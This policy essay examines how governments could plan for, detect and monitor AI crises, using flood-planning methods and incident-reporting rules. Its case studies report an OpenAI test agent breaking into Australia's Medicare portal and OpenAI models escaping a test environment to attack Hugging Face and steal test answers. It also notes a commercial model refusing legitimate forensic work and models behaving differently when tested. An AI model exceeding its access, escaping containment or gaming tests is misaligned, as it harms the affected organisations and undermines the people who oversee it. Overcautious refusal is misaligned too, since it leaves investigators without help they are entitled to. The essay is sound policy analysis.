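Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends emergency back-channels between decision-makers in different countries and regular exchanges between their technical experts. Mengesha and colleagues cite its finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber-attack and the COVID-19 pandemic rather than beforehand.

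China may be an easier partner in an AI crisis than American debates suggest. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, and its framework for AI safety recognises both loss of control and the misuse of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Listing these incidents in a plan doesn't prove that China can respond to them, but it gives foreign officials a reason to ask who their contact in Beijing would be.

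### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and asked it to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

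| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, and takes the portal offline | 88 |
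| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

No Australian official noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after its models attacked other companies. At a parliamentary hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The government's investigation will also examine why its systems missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

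Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mostly that OpenAI had taken too long and had used a public mailbox for security tips instead of contacting the government directly. The company explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the hearing that the company should have shared its information sooner, even if it was incomplete.

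Better reporting would have removed only part of the delay. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. If OpenAI had done so once it documented the breach, the email would have arrived on about 13 August, four weeks earlier but still eight weeks after the break-in. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by the agency, could have shortened those eight weeks.

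The email then went unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily mailbox check, even though the agency's security centre operates around the clock. A hotline of the kind that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have prevented this delay cheaply. Auditors inside OpenAI might have raised the alarm in August, but they would presumably have worked for the American government, so Australia would have depended on it to pass on the warning.

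Services Australia could take its own portal offline without asking anyone, and it had already done so when the prime minister's office learned of the breach. Central coordination wasn't needed to contain the damage from an incident this small.

The agency had to work out what kind of event this was. It treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw and graded its impact as low. By the usual measure that was correct, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. But the agency based the grade on what the agent had read, and took little account of the fact that an AI system had broken into a government server on its own initiative. The country's AI Safety Institute, which existed for questions like that, heard about the breach only after an official in the minister's office asked on the ninth day whether anyone had involved it. The official wanted this done soon, "as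 we will get asked when they were advised".

Naming a lead institution beforehand, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest, might have avoided this, but only if the agency's cybersecurity staff knew they had to tell that institution about any break-in by an AI agent, whatever the impact.

The government also relied on OpenAI to learn how far the problem extended. When the government announced the breach, ministers knew of three other government websites the agents had visited, and they described those visits as normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

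The legal position was also unclear. Officials told the minister on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications. Within a week, the deputy prime minister said the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but a new taskforce is considering whether the country's laws suit a break-in by an AI agent. Part of the difficulty is presumably that no person decided to break in.

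Similar break-ins could happen elsewhere. About six weeks before the Australian announcement, former officials and security experts warned that old systems, contractors and the US government's own use of AI could open a path into federal networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). The Medicare portal was also an old system, and Australia now plans to move its data to a newer one.

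### Hugging Face: a quick alarm and an unknown attacker

At Hugging Face, detection worked much better. The company's monitoring system, which uses an AI model to pick out suspicious patterns in server logs, spotted the attack. The whole attack took a single weekend, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. So an intrusion by AI agents can be detected, and a government agency could buy similar monitoring, though a company that specialises in AI has better staff to run it.

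Hugging Face couldn't tell whose AI had attacked it. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards removed, or an open one that anybody can download. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, having broken out of a test environment to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills (ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*).

Those days of uncertainty would have mattered a great deal to a government. If the model belongs to a known company, officials can ask the company to stop it. If it is an open model on rented machines, they have to find the machines, and a shut-off law doesn't help until they do. The attack ran from many short-lived computing environments, and its control points moved between public services, so switching off one server wouldn't have been enough. Governments therefore need to be able to trace an attack to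 its source, as a step between detecting it and containing it.

When Hugging Face tried to investigate, it asked a commercial AI model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to more capable models only after the incident.

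A government's incident team could face the same refusal during a crisis. Neither the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues nor those from CNAS include giving investigators access to AI models, though a government could arrange this in advance with a contract and a few test runs. Many governments would also hesitate to depend on a rival country's model for this work, even if it ran on their own machines.

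Neither breach tested the four containment capabilities that the pilot reserved for the worst cases. OpenAI still controlled the computers running its models, and in Australia the agent's work had ended months before anyone in government heard of it. Detecting these breaches also differs from the detection problem that worries many researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. A victim can find a break-in in its own logs, but early signs of scheming would mostly appear in the developer's tests, and a government can see them only if it has staff at the developer or the developer reports them.

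Incidents on the Australian scale may become common. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about break-ins and other unintended actions by its agents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should expect a steady series of AI accidents, each well below a national catastrophe but costly in total. If he is right, governments will have frequent chances to practise their response and find gaps in it, such as a mailbox that nobody reads at the weekend.

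## How is the plan monitored, and what should trigger a revision?

Services Australia could have found the weakness in its security mailbox by sending it a test email on a Friday night. Plans for floods and AI crises need small checks like this one, because a plan can fail if the threat has changed since officials wrote it, or if the capability they promised doesn't exist or doesn't work.

| Question | Indicator for the water plan | Indicator for a power to shut off servers |
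|---|---|---|
| Has the threat changed? | Break-ins to water companies' control systems each quarter | The longest hacking task that an AI model completes without help |
| Does the capability exist? | Roadworthy tankers with drivers under contract | A law in force and an official on duty who may use it |
| Does it work? | Hours from an unannounced alarm to the first delivery at a hospital | Hours from a practice order to the shutdown of a test server |

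A good result on one row is little evidence of good results on the others. A ministry may have forty tankers but find in an exercise that only twelve drivers turn up. Even if all forty tankers arrive on time, the plan can still be out of date, because criminals may now be able to stop the pumps in three cities at once.

### Letters, statements and exercises

In its progress letters to parliament, the Dutch cabinet mainly answers the second question. The ministries report on their own work, and a finished measure may never have been tested. According to the NCTV, the Dutch cycle is meant to check whether measures are still adequate as threats develop, which requires answers to all three questions.

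Britain's equivalent is the Annual Resilience Statement. The Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister delivered the 2026 statement in July as the government published its new risk register (Defence Online, 2026). The UK Government's implementation report from the same month includes some figures that outsiders could check later. For example, the government is upgrading emergency telephone systems at 47 sites and has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023. These figures measure effort and equipment, but not whether a call would get through in a national power cut or whether the trained officials make better decisions. Many of the other achievements in the report are strategies, guidance and commitments to future work.

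Exercises are the best of these tools for the third question. In Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, departments, devolved governments and local forums worked through a simulated pandemic over three main days. The government used the first findings in its March 2026 pandemic strategy but did not plan to publish its report on the exercise until winter 2026. Until that report appears, parliament can't check whether the strategy deals with the weaknesses the exercise exposed.

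The next large test is Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a home defence exercise in 2027 that IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* describes as the largest of its kind in decades. Over several days, alongside a NATO exercise, ministers and hundreds of officials will respond to simulated cyber-attacks and other threats. The Cabinet Office is also updating the "War Books", the classified plans for how departments respond to a conflict, for the first time since 2004. The exercise could show whether departments can carry out those plans together.

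The exercise will be less useful for testing how players handle surprise, since they know roughly when it will happen, or for testing their stamina, since a real crisis could last for months. It also can't show how likely an attack is. With little extra effort, the organisers could also use it to test plans for AI. On the second day, they might tell the players that the attacker is an escaped AI model whose developer is in California, and see who calls whom.

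### Dutch flood plans that say when to change

Progress reports and exercises show how well a government's current plan is working, but not when to switch to another. Dutch water managers have a method for deciding this, which *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out for a delta where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

Planners first define success, such as no floods and a water shortage at most once in ten years. For each measure, they then estimate its tipping point, the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough. The measure's "sell-by date" is when those conditions occur, which depends on the scenario. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years from now, give or take 10. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, where each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and they have to switch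 to another measure before then.

Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a large lake that a dam separates from the sea. They estimate that the existing policy would work for about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten. After that, the country could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and pump out the excess water. A higher lake would also store more fresh water for dry summers. If the government chose the pumps, it would give up that extra storage, and the map shows this decades in advance. The figures come from preliminary modelling and expert judgement, and the paper presents the case only as an illustration.

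The planners also need to know how long the next measure takes to prepare. With invented numbers, suppose the lake can no longer drain once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, and new pumps take 12 years to design, fund and build. The latest safe moment to order them is when the sea reaches

threshold = limit − yearly rise × lead time

If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, the threshold is 30 − 7.2 = 22.8 centimetres, which the sea reaches in year 38. At 12 millimetres a year, the threshold is 15.6 centimetres, which the sea reaches in year 13. A government that kept the 22.8-centimetre threshold while the sea rose at the faster rate would order the pumps in year 19 and receive them in year 31, six years after the drainage failed. The signpost therefore has to include the speed of change as well as the level.

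Good signposts are hard to choose. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, describe how the Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood protection and fresh water, approached the task. PBL's *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016) had advised the programme to monitor outside developments, and the programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts. The signposts are meant to be measurable, give enough warning, rarely raise false alarms or miss real changes, and convince the officials who have to act.

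These requirements conflict. The worldwide average sea level gives an earlier signal than measurements on the Dutch coast, where natural variation hides the trend. But flood damage or frequent storm barrier closures are more likely to persuade a minister, because they concern something the government is responsible for. The Signal Group watches both kinds of signal. It counts alarms at the storm barriers as well as closures, since alarms are more frequent and a trend should show up in them sooner.

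The group's first work led to an early warning that the sea might rise faster than the programme had assumed. The programme responded with more research but did not change the plan. That was reasonable given a weak signal, but it means there is no evidence yet that the monitoring system can make a government switch plans. Some of the people involved doubted that they needed the system at all, because the programme already reviewed its plans every six years.

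### AI progress and the planning calendar

A review every six years may be frequent enough for the sea, but AI may need more frequent ones. The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is based on the "time horizon" of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success.

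If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold over a three-year Dutch cycle. If models at the start of the cycle could manage a one-hour task, those at the end could manage one of about thirteen working weeks. Over a six-year strategy the factor is more than 260,000, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

Even over three years, the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Growth is about 5,000-fold with METR's 89-day doubling time, but 35-fold with one of seven months, which is roughly the average since 2019.

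METR's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which came three years later, is at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. By then, the Dutch security strategy for 2023 to 2029 was halfway through its term.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it said that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A time horizon measures AI capability, which is not the same as attacker capability.

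Some proposals for AI call for more frequent reviews. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the US cybersecurity agency reassess AI's effects on the ten most vulnerable national functions at least every one to two years. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 8-fold to 64-fold between reviews.

A government doesn't have to rewrite its whole plan at that pace. Some parts rest on facts that hardly change from year to year, such as the number of hospitals that need water, and officials can review those parts on the normal calendar. They can attach signposts to the parts that depend on what AI can do.

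The calculation for the pumps works here too, except that AI progress multiplies:

threshold = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose ministers want a shut-off law in force before AI models can complete four-week tasks, or 160 working hours, and the law takes two years to pass. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years, so ministers have to start drafting when models reach 160 ÷ 64 = 2.5 hours. GPT-5 passed that in August 2025, with 214 minutes in METR's January table. If the doubling takes seven months, the threshold is about 15 hours, which models had passed by the spring of 2026. It is therefore time to start drafting under either trend. The threshold would be beyond what METR can reliably measure only if progress slowed to about one doubling a year, which would put it at 40 hours. The four-week limit is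 invented, and a real government would have to derive its own from a scenario.

### Test results and developers' promises

Test results, like the worldwide sea level, give the earliest warning, because a laboratory can measure a model's abilities before anyone misuses them. Both measures can also seem remote, so a minister may not see what a test score has to do with hospitals. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

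Developers' if-then commitments set thresholds for test results, and a government could use these as signposts instead of inventing its own. OpenAI's risk ratings show how quickly models can reach such thresholds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low cyber risk in August 2024 and a newer system a medium one in early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", its top level. OpenAI revised its rating system during this period, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the rise from low to "Critical" took about two years.

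The developer also sets the threshold and can change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A government that uses a company's threshold as a signpost should therefore write the definition into its own plan, so that the signpost stays the same if the company changes its policy.

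### What developers have to report

Incident reports come later than test results but are more convincing, because they describe something that has happened. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

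*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the EU and Californian definitions apply only after someone has been harmed. The one exception it identifies in California is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The theft of a model's weights counts there only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but cannot see what the thieves do with the model afterwards, and the authorities may see the later attack without knowing which model the attackers used. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable in California, since nobody was hurt.

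Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
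| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that officials should assess them together? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe"? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Permanence | Does lasting damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

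The third criterion needs no proof of harm. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The fourth is based on EU rules that require banks to count together computer failures with the same root cause. One sexualised fake image might count as a minor incident, but users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 an hour at the peak.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and found that five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which was screened out at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring that confirmation could be a serious flaw in a crisis like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim didn't at first know whose model had attacked it. The scoring may also be inconsistent. The fake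 images passed the severity test when counted together, but Gomez and colleagues also write that the images didn't reach the required level in any single category of harm. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

Some AI harms are chronic and don't occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the rule were to escalate whenever such harm exists, it would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For a chronic AI risk, the signpost would be an unusual rise in the rate of harm. Developers would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't do at present.

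*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a broader trigger. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down its argument that the model doesn't endanger national security, and afterwards report any event that weakened the argument, whether or not the event did harm. This would catch many near misses. But the proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which was still in internal testing.

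British law is further behind. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, requires providers of essential services to report more kinds of cyber incident, as Narayan told parliament in March. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government widened the reporting test again in September and was exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. ITPro notes that in October ministers were also considering near-miss reporting but had still not committed to a duty on developers.

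### What if people dispute the threshold?

An objection to any signpost is that people will dispute it most as a model nears the threshold, which is when the signpost matters most. Few people object to a threshold while models are far below it. Once a model gets close, a company may stand to lose billions, rival experts will find faults in the test, and ministers will have a reason to wait for better evidence. METR's time horizons show that the problem is real, because the measurements became unreliable just as models began to complete tasks long enough that they might worry a government.

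One reply is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is too vague to settle whether a model can manage 20 hours or 40, but it is precise enough to show that the model has passed a threshold of 2.5 or 15 hours. Planners have to set low thresholds anyway, because responses take time to prepare.

Attaching a modest action, such as a review, to an uncertain signal also helps. Suppose a review costs €200,000, nine alarms in ten are false, and the tenth lets the government avoid €50 million of harm. Ten reviews cost €2 million, so reviewing every alarm is well worth the money. Officials will also argue much less over holding a review than over closing a data centre.

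Governments can also decide in advance who has the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It did this about three weeks before it confirmed the rating. A state could adopt the same rule and carry out its review unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. It could also set a fixed date for the next review, whatever the signposts show, in case every test misses the change.

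These replies work less well for drastic measures. If a false alarm could switch off a hospital's computers, ministers will want strong evidence before they act, and they may have to decide while experts still disagree. The plan should name the person who makes that decision, and the 2027 exercise would be a good chance for them to practise it.
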